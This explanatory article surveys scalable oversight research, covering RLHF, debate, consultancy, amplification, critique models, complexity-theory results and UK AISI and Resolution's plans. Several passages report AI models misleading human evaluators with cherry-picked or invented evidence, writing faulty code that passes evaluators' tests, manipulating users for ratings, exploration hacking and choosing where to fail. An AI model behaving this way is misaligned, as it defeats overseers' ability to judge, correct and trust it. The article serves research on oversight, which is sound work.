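# Using theory and small experiments to find out which scalable oversight methods work, and when

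## Supervising AI work that people cannot check themselves

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate well without help. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focuses on systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes a big report on public policy. A reader who does not understand the science has no good way to tell the system how to improve the report. Most proposals use additional AI systems to help the person judging the work. Researchers look for specific ways each proposal could reward a wrong or dishonest answer, and study them in mathematical models and small experiments before anyone relies on the method at full scale.

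### Why training on approval needs a competent judge

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the language model until its outputs score higher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as very effective as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. But if an assistant produces a million lines of complicated code, the paper argues, nobody can say reliably whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

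*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: an answer's correctness, which experts with unlimited time could establish; the rating a hurried person gives it; and the score from an automatic stand-in for those ratings. Training directly increases only the last. When raters overlook some kind of error, the stand-in misses it too. An answer that merely looks right then scores as high as one that is right, and if it is easier to produce, training will tend to favor it, even if nobody intends any deception.

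Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing evaluators without making them more correct, using models of about seven billion parameters, which was small for the time. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, and paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading questions and 14 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

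The programming result is slightly weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately built a real human weakness into the training reward. They had noticed that evaluators write only two or three simple tests per program, so they made the reward depend on the two simplest tests. On the reading task, one of the two reward models was trained on ordinary public preference data, and approval rose more than correctness there too.

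Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) raised the same concern at a larger scale in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. User-reported satisfaction is easy to measure and usually tracks what is good for people, but an agent that maximises it hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### A social science study with hundreds of choices

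*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains why oversight is hard using the example of an AI agent that receives survey data and a question and returns a finished social science study with its code. The assignment specifies the data and the question but leaves nearly everything else open, such as which respondents to include, what to control for, and which statistical model to fit. It also leaves some requirements unstated, for instance that the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the study around the most surprising one.

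Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. One of their four questions was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten candidate models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers used a short paragraph in the prompt to give some agents a pro-immigration outlook and others an anti-immigration one, but did not instruct any of them to reach a particular result. The two groups tended to report opposite effects from the same data. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

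Reviewers passed most of the reports. Across the four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, a majority of the PhD-level human reviewers passed 31. The reviewers read summaries about as detailed as a published article. The problem was largely in the 99 specifications that each report left out. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes the same kind of steering. Changing the persona or underlying model shifts the conclusions, even among analyses that a judge has approved.

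Suppose a developer trains the agent on readers' approval. A study picked from a hundred attempts can read exactly like one the agent planned in advance, so both get the same reward. If readers enjoy striking findings, the cherry-picked study gets more. Miao and colleagues logged every specification, so the evidence of cherry-picking exists, but a judge with one afternoon cannot go through hundreds of model fits and the reasoning behind each. Someone or something has to show the judge the relevant part of the record.

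### Six ways to arrange the judging

A protocol is a set of rules for who says what to the judge and how the judge's verdict becomes a reward or a decision. The judge is the weaker party and can be a human or a model. Suppose the judge must decide whether the study's main conclusion holds.

In direct judgement, the simplest case, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and decides without hearing an argument from any AI system. When developers train on the verdict, they reward the agent if the judge accepts the study. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use the version without training as a baseline that a useful protocol should beat in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

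In consultancy, an AI system (the consultant) argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge reads its case, can question it for a fixed number of rounds, and then decides. The consultant earns a reward if the judge chooses the answer it argued for. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, but in "open" consultancy it chooses which answer to defend.

Kenton and colleagues chose that half-and-half assignment to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary users are already in a consultancy when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a harsher variant of consultancy called "propaganda", in which the judge hears the argument once and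 cannot ask questions.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before the judge. In the original version, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both debaters read the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge sees the whole exchange and names a winner. Each debater is rewarded for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent that notices that the agent restricted its sample after seeing the results has an incentive to point it out. The proposal rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues regard as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

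In amplification, a person splits a question they cannot answer alone into easier ones, such as whether the agent chose its control variables before it saw any estimates. Copies of the current AI system answer the easier questions, and the person combines the answers while looking only at the pieces. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the system is trained to reproduce the combined answer in one step rather than to win a contest. The slightly better system then helps with the next round of questions.

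A second model can critique the agent's output by listing its problems without changing it. A judge reads both the output and the critique before giving a verdict, which can serve as the agent's reward. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), the critiques go to the people who label the answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) use RLHF to train the critic to write feedback that helps people evaluate code.

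Unlike the other methods, training a strong model on a weaker one's labels does nothing to improve the judge. In the set-up of Burns and colleagues, a small model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trains to match those labels. The small model is therefore the judge. It sees the example alone, and training rewards the larger model for agreeing with its labels. The hope is that the larger model has already learned roughly what a sound study looks like, and that imperfect labels are enough to bring this knowledge out.

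Many experiments skip the training and only measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. This requires someone who knows the right answer. In sandwiching, for example, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts then check the result.

### Vocabulary from complexity theory

Several of these protocols depend on judging an argument, or part of one, being easier than doing the whole task. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has precise terms for this difference. Irving and colleagues compare a task that a person can demonstrate to a problem whose answer is easy to compute, and a task that a person can only judge to one whose answer is easy to check.

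A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "is this number prime?". Theorists use L for the set of inputs whose answer is yes, and write L(x) = 1 when x is in L. For the study, x would be the paper with its data and code, and L(x) = 1 would mean that the conclusion holds.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. Comparing every pair in a list of n names takes about n² steps, while trying every subset takes 2ⁿ. With 100 names, that is ten thousand steps versus roughly 10³⁰. Theorists use "polynomial" as shorthand for "feasible", although some polynomial-time algorithms are too slow to use and some others are fast enough in practice without being polynomial.

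*P* is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Primality is one of them.

*NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can quickly check whether 300 given users are all friends, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

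*PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The answer is yes if the first player has a move such that, whatever the reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. There is no obvious short proof that the answer is yes.

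### Which classes are known to differ

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, but no one has proved that any two of the three classes differ. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe P and NP differ. The question has been open since 1971, and on 3 December 2026 Fortnow told readers not to expect an AI proof soon.

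The proven separations are between classes that are further apart. PSPACE is strictly larger than NL, a class of problems that need very little memory (logarithmic in n), and strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, which allows an exponential amount. Since P and NP sit between NL and PSPACE, at least one of the steps from NL to P, P to NP, or NP to PSPACE must lead to a strictly larger class, but nobody knows which.

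Two results from the autumn of 2026 are closely related to this question, but neither settles it. In November, Anthropic proved that VP differs from VNP, and OpenAI proved it later the same day. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture and concerns computing with additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that theorists have seen it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the consequences are limited because the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial and offers nothing new for NP problems such as the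 travelling salesman.

Part of the theory of oversight therefore depends on the unproven belief that P does not equal PSPACE. If they were equal, a polynomial-time judge could settle every PSPACE question alone, and debaters could only help the judge settle those questions faster.

### Provers, verifiers and strategies

An *oracle* is a black box that answers questions of a fixed kind in a single step. Theorists model a person as a *human-judgement oracle*, which takes a simple question, such as "does this published paper support the claim?", and returns 1 or 0. The number of queries a protocol makes is then a measure of how much human time it uses.

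In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a limited verifier, who may toss coins and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of two balls is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, secretly either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the difference answers correctly every time, and after twenty rounds this convinces the verifier, who still cannot tell the colours apart.

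*Completeness* means that an honest participant defending a true claim can win. The ball game has this property because a truthful prover always answers correctly. A protocol without it would reject careful studies that the agent has no way to defend. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high enough probability. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. A protocol without soundness would accept cherry-picked studies.

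The two remaining terms come from game theory and describe what players have an incentive to do. A *dominant strategy* is best for a player whatever the others do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, you can never do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is an outcome in which one player commits first and the other responds as well as it can, as when a tax office announces its audit rules and taxpayers then decide what to declare.

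Li and colleagues regard a Stackelberg guarantee as technically much weaker than a dominant-strategy one. A critic whose honest strategy is dominant can follow it without knowing how the agent cheats. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, the critic has a winning reply to each way of cheating but must find it, and that reply may depend on the cheating in complicated ways.

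## How an obstacle becomes a recommendation about which method to scale

Developers could arrange the judging in far more ways than they could test at full scale, and tests on today's models may miss failures that only stronger systems produce. In an interview that Tom Reed recorded on 29 June 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, described how he hopes to narrow the choice. Researchers would name an obstacle, a specific way in which a protocol can reward a wrong or dishonest answer. They would write a mathematical model or design a small experiment in which the obstacle appears, and show that one protocol works despite it and another fails. Then they would tell AI developers which protocol to try on their own systems.

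Irving hopes developers can use this advice to decide which part of a very large space of methods to search. He does not expect it to be finely tuned, because outsiders cannot see much of how a company trains its models.

His example of an obstacle comes from the board game Go. If you train a program against one weak opponent whose strength never changes, it soon picks up moves that work only against that opponent. It wins its training games and then loses badly to a strong player. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment were a weak opponent of this kind, with only a few simple tests. Experimenters can study this problem without a superhuman system. They could train small models to convince a deliberately weak judge, once under each of two protocols, and have a stronger judge check which protocol produced more correct answers.

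Some obstacles turn up in experiments before anyone has a theory of them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that debates between people, which Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, exposed the problem of false arguments whose flaw neither side can find. He said a mathematical model of the problem was easy to write down afterwards.

### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

Irving worries about superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than people, and nobody can experiment on those yet. He describes three ways of "buying the future". Researchers can study the most capable models available now, which is mainly what the AI companies do. They can scale an experiment down so that a small model runs into an obstacle that would otherwise appear later, in a much stronger model. Or they can use theory and write a mathematical model of the superintelligent case.

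Experiments with current models are a poor way to study long debates, where Irving expects some of the obstacles to appear. He said that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points.

In May 2025, the alignment team of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) published a research agenda that lists three designs for scaled-down experiments. The first is sandwiching, which tests a protocol on tasks where experts can still check the result. The team warns that such tasks may be unusually easy to oversee, so a protocol could pass and still fail on harder ones. The second tests an assumption of a theorem instead of the whole protocol. If a proof requires that small errors in an argument do not change its conclusion, researchers can introduce small errors and see whether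 the conclusion changes. In the third, a red team trains bad goals into a model, and other researchers apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did. They then measure how much of the bad behaviour is left.

A theoretical model does not have to describe a neural network in detail. Irving compares this to physics, where people can write down a theory of steel beams without a theory of atoms. He would like to model a superintelligent system as fast reasoning plus many heuristics, which are learned hunches that give an answer without a written derivation. He would then ask which oversight protocols stay reliable.

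Irving told 80,000 Hours that so far nobody can prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work, and that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". Theorists have proved many results about debate, but each one assumes something helpful, such as players with unlimited computing power or a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving is asking for a proof that holds despite the known obstacles.

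### What the AI companies are betting on

Irving describes the strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as "some version of" character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. In scalable oversight, models help supervise the training of models, so that supervision can keep pace as they improve. Character training is meant to give a model generally good dispositions, so that it supervises well. Monitoring should catch the bad behaviour that gets through. The companies refine these methods mostly by experimenting on their current models, and Irving thinks they do hardly any theory.

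Irving thinks the companies' approach could work, and he understands why they take it, since decades of machine learning have taught researchers that experiments work. But he objects that all of the companies' evidence comes from models that people can still more or less supervise, and he expects behaviour to change once they can't. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019. As Irving recalls, Amodei thought then that if you train a model on good behaviour and scale it up, the good behaviour will generalise.

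Irving's favourite counterexample is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but wrote racist poems. Reed objected that a much more capable model would not make that mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but said developers should not rely on it as much as they do. Sparrow shows how good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new kind of task, and a superintelligent system would face many such tasks. But this is an anecdote about a weak model, and it does not show that anything special happens at human level.

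The companies' best reply is that they can find mistakes and fix them. Irving's account of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, partly supports this. The program once looked superhuman when it played against itself and its past versions, but then a human beat it easily. The team changed something and the program went on to win. Irving expects this sort of tinkering to keep working for capabilities, because a developer eventually notices that a model is bad at its job. But if a superintelligent model has bad goals, the developer may find out only after deployment, when it is too late to try again.

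### A worked case: the judge as a black box

Nobody can write a person down as a formula, and theorists have already taken that obstacle through most of these steps. Under the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, the polynomial-memory class. The proof stops working when the verifier has to consult a human. Otherwise, the theorem would seem to imply that one AI system could prove its claims to a much weaker judge without an opponent.

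The theorem's proof turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 1 when at least one of the two is true. These expressions also have values when x and y are other numbers. At x = 5 and y = 7, for example, "x or y" is 1 − (−4)(−6) = −23. Such values have no meaning in logic, but they help the verifier catch a lying prover by testing its claims about large polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so if the degree is 3 and the verifier picks from a million values, a false polynomial passes a test with probability at most three in a million.

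If the statement depends on the human-judgement oracle, which stands in for a person in the theory, the verifier needs to know how the oracle answers a question in which one digit is 5. But the oracle takes only questions written in zeros and ones, so the verifier has no answer to check the prover against. The problem extends beyond this one proof. Theorists showed in the 1990s that if the oracle's answers are random, then with probability one there are PSPACE statements about that oracle that no single prover can establish to a polynomial-time verifier.

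A result *relativises* if it still holds when every participant can query the same black box, whatever the box contains. The theorem about a single prover does not relativise, but the corresponding theorem for two competing provers does. In that game, the provers take turns filling a formula's blanks with zeros and ones, one trying to make the formula true and the other false. Every blank holds a 0 or a 1 when the judge decides, so every question for the human is well formed.

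This obstacle gives developers a reason to try debate before single-prover protocols when the work depends on human judgement, but it does not rule out single provers. If a claim has a short written proof and a person can check each line, one prover can hand over the proof, and this works with any oracle. The obstacle also does not apply where a computer program can do all the checking, because theorists can write a program down as a formula.

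*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful, and it constructs single-prover proofs that work with an oracle in two special cases. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the second, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so it has a value at inputs such as 5. Human judgement probably does not resemble a low-degree polynomial. The robust case seems more promising, because a conclusion that rests on hundreds of separate pieces of evidence may well survive a few mistakes about them.

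Researchers use relativising as a rule of thumb for which proofs are relevant to oversight, but a protocol whose proof relativises can still be useless. The oracle represents human judgements that people cannot fully explain. AI systems also make judgements they cannot explain, and a single oracle that everyone can query does not represent those.

In the study of P versus NP, the same property is a handicap. P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others, so no argument that relativises can settle the question. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this is one of complexity theory's most celebrated results, and he would like alignment researchers to value their own obstacles as highly.

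### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

The strongest guarantee that Irving and his colleagues hope to prove for a protocol that passes every such test is asymptotic. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded in 2026, defines an asymptotic guarantee as an assurance that a training protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if some parameters, such as training time and the amount of data, are large enough. One way to write this is that for every error rate ε above zero, there is an amount of resources N such that a system trained with at least N gives correct answers with probability at least 1 − ε.

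This guarantee does not show that N is small enough to be practical, and it does not cover the systems developers build. Resolution notes that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it does not plan to prove them there. It proposes proving guarantees under stated assumptions about training, then bringing real training as close as possible to those assumptions.

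UK AISI's debate plan makes it easier to see how much such a theorem would leave open. The team works with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each part. Its sketch for a system trained by debate has four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the players play it well.
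- The system will behave in deployment much as it did in training.
- It is safe enough for the system to be correct most of the time.

A theorem about the protocol supports the second claim. The first can be false even if the theorem is true. One possible reason is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. The third can be false if deployment brings situations unlike anything in the training data.

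The last claim is harder to establish than it looks because, as UK AISI points out, a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to fail. Imagine a system that gives a million answers a day with an error rate of one in ten thousand, or about a hundred wrong answers a day. If the errors are randomly scattered, as standard learning theory assumes, most will probably fall on questions where little is at stake. But a system that chooses where to fail could make all hundred errors on questions about its own safety. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no decision depends on a single answer, but says that high-stakes uses need something more robust.

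The team acknowledged in 2025 that it was far from a safety case of this kind. Theory predicted that debate would not converge even to approximate honesty, because some arguments have flaws that are too hard to find.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

UK AISI's alignment team developed much of this programme while Irving was the institute's chief scientist. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on in parallel, using proofs or experiments. Many of these problems belong to fields such as complexity theory and game theory, so the team set out to pay specialists in those fields to work on them.

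The money came through the Alignment Project, a fund that opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million by the first awards in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund, so companies that do little theory themselves are helping to pay for others to do it. The fund received more than 800 applications and made 60 awards. It covers much more than scalable oversight. One award went to economists studying how rules and incentives could shape AI systems' behaviour, and another to Stanford researchers working on a more predictable training algorithm. UK AISI had planned a second round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

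By then Irving and some of the team had left to start Resolution, a nonprofit based in Berkeley. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent, and Irving announced the new name two weeks later, after learning that a formal verification start-up already used the old one. The other founders come from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. At launch, Resolution said it aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only backer so far. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

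Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail. Besides scalable oversight, the launch post lists learning theory, game theory and "personas", which are clusters of traits in a model's behaviour. Resolution expects some of these bets to fill gaps in others. For example, a debate protocol may have a safe equilibrium, but that doesn't help if practical training never reaches it. Researchers might be able to use learning theory to find out whether it will. The bets do not all rest on a shared view of the problem. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says that the team's members do not want their arrival to be read as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

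Resolution also plans to spend heavily on AI models that do research. Theory suits these models because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas someone has to judge what an experiment means. But checking a proof does not show that the theorem was worth proving, and Resolution suspects that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

Resolution will not do large training runs itself, so the final step of the method depends on AI companies taking its advice. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that fail. He said a method that is two to ten times slower might be acceptable during a temporary pause in AI development but would be hard to adopt in the middle of a race.

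## What debate and amplification achieve with ideal participants

The 2018 paper that proposed AI debate also contains the earliest theorem about it. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, which can be any polynomial-time algorithm. They gave the AI systems unlimited computing power and worked out which questions H could settle under different protocols.

Without an argument, H can settle only the problems it can solve alone, which are those in P. If a single AI system gives H an argument, H can settle the problems in NP. That is enough for a claim like "the agent dropped respondents after it saw the results", which one entry in the agent's log can prove, but not for "the study contains no serious error", because there may be no short proof that every possible error is absent.

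A second AI system helps with claims like this. Alice defends the study with an argument x, Bob answers with his most damaging objection y, and H decides whether the objection holds. Alice can guarantee a win if some x survives every y. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Theorists call the class of such problems Σ₂P. Each further statement moves the debate up one class. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between optimal players settles every problem in PSPACE.

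### Walking down one path

A formula with three letters, each standing for 0 or 1, is enough to show how the game works. Suppose the claim is that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes two conditions true: at least one of x and y is 1, and z differs from y. Alice says the claim is true and chooses x and z. Bob says it is false and chooses y. They move in the order x, y, z, and there are eight possible games:

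| x | y | Result if z = 0 | Result if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| 0 | 1 | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| 1 | 0 | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| 1 | 1 | Alice wins | Bob wins |

If Alice starts with x = 0, Bob replies y = 0 and she loses whichever z she chooses. If she starts with x = 1, she can win by choosing the opposite of Bob's y for z. So the claim is true, and a perfect Alice always wins. The judge sees only the game they played, say x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, and checks the two conditions on it. With 100 letters there would be about 10³⁰ possible games, and the judge would still check just one.

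The result of that one game is evidence about the games nobody played only if both players chose their moves well. If Alice must choose z before Bob chooses y, the table stays the same, but the claim becomes false because Bob can always copy her z. If he carelessly picks the other value, the judge sees the same winning position as before and accepts the false claim.

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how a debate can narrow a lie down to a claim the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the numbers 0–7, which contain four primes, and 8–15, which contain two. To reach seven, she must give a false count for at least one half. Say she claims three primes in 8–15. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half and she has to split it again, so she claims two in 12–15. He points there,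 and she claims one in 14–15. When he points to that pair, she has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime. The judge tests the number she names, and Alice loses.

This took four splits, and numbers of up to 200 binary digits would take 200. The fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10³⁰ steps to count the primes among those numbers, while the judge only has to check some sums and test whether one number is prime.

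The same halving proves the theorem. A program with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps. Alice states the memory's contents at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half contains an error. After polynomially many rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. This kind of debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can explore the whole game tree one path at a time.

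The mathematics is older than the proposal. Li and colleagues trace the idea of computationally unlimited provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge needs to read very little of the transcript.

### What a debate in ordinary language would look like

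Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Alice, who proposed Alaska, argues that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't think it can change the judge's mind again. It never covers the beaches or the weather, because each side is supposed to pick its strongest line of argument and stick to it. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

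When a question is too hard to settle in a debate of reasonable length, Alice can say so, and Bob can challenge her. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. The two can play on for up to 100 moves, with Bob trying to finish the game and Alice trying to prolong it. If the game is still unfinished after that, Alice has shown that her admission of ignorance was justified. Irving and colleagues point out that the judge has to reward such admissions, but not so much that claiming ignorance becomes the best answer to every question.

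### The matching result for amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and they expect the two to have similar power in theory. PSPACE can be defined through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification.

In the prime-counting example, a person counts the primes below 16 by asking one copy of the model about 0–7 and another about 8–15, then adding their answers. The same procedure produces the training answers for each smaller range, down to single numbers, which the person can test. If the model reproduces these answers perfectly, it is right about single numbers, therefore about pairs, and eventually about the whole range, without anyone arguing for a false answer.

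The blog post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* contains a full proof that amplification reaches PSPACE. In the proof, the person receives a snapshot of a computer's memory, carries out one step of the program, and asks the model how the program ends from the new snapshot. The person's work stays polynomial because the memory is polynomial in size.

A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that amplification can reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains all of PSPACE. HCH is the idealised end point of amplification, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult copies of their own, and so on. In the "weak" version, they exchange only ordinary text. The new proof replaces the snapshot with narrower questions, such as what a particular memory cell contained at step i. Each answer depends on a few facts about the previous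 step, and the questions stay short even when i is as large as 2¹⁰⁰, which has only 31 digits.

This proof doesn't justify ranking the methods by complexity class. The chain of questions it uses can be exponentially long, and the model has to answer every one correctly. In practice, a model learns easy questions before the ones that depend on them, so it could never reach the end of a chain that long.

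In amplification, a person (or a model trained to imitate one) has to think of the useful subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent looks for the weak point, so debate could still work when no human could find that point. Debate can also be shorter. Suppose the question is which holiday destination is best, and the judge can compare any two. Alice names one, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the judge needs only those two statements to decide. Amplification has to work through the candidates in stages.

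### What the proofs assume

Both results describe ideal participants, and they depend on several conditions:

- The AI systems have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs the exact counts and Bob needs them to know which half is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side may have to simulate exponentially many steps. When both sides have limited power, a false argument may contain a flaw that neither can find.
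- Debaters play optimally. In amplification, the model reproduces the combined answers without error.
- The judge is accurate. H never misjudges the final position, whereas people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe.
- The claim can be decomposed. In debate, one line of argument has to be enough to settle it. In amplification, a person has to be able to split the question and combine the answers. Irving and colleagues say this works well when the evidence combines by something like addition, but they are unsure about messier judgements.
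- The judging rule suits the problem. The theorem lets the designer choose a different H for each problem, and a human judge offers less freedom than that.
- The evidence is genuine. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never gets to see the coin.
- The computation involves no chance. If each step of a simulation includes random noise, Alice can pick noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to a wildly improbable result. Fixing the random numbers in advance rescues the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

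A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and optimal play would solve such problems, then nobody can build an optimal player. Safety arguments that rely on optimal play would therefore not cover any system that people could train. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, and compared the theorems to convergence proofs for reinforcement learning, which also assume unlimited data and computing power.

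The objection is right about what the theorem guarantees. Irving and colleagues call the complexity classes "analogies only". They inferred from the theorem that a weak judge does not, in principle, limit how much a strong system can usefully be trained to do. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges and real training come close to this.

### A debate about a handwritten digit

In 2018, language models could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole digit, which was hidden from the judge. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel that contained ink, four or six in total. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

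The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from random inked pixels. After the last turn, it picked whichever of the two claimed digits it rated more likely. An untrained search program chose the players' moves. Before each move, it tried out 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge about every one. For each image, the researchers ran games against all nine possible lies, and counted the image as a win for honesty only if none of the lies succeeded.

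| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures average over who moved first, since the second player had an advantage. Requiring the liar to commit to a digit in advance made a large difference. If the liar has claimed an 8, the honest player only needs pixels that count against an 8. Without this requirement, the same few pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits.

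Most of the lies that still worked involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. The obvious way for the honest player to refute an 8 is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but players could reveal only inked pixels.

The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when a weak judge sees a few pieces of evidence that two strong opponents have chosen. The players could test their moves on the judge itself, so their play was fairly close to the optimal play in the theorem, but the experiment therefore cannot show that training would produce such players. The players also saw more than the judge, and this advantage may differ from reasoning better. The only baseline was random pixels, so the experiment didn't test how the judge would do in a consultancy.

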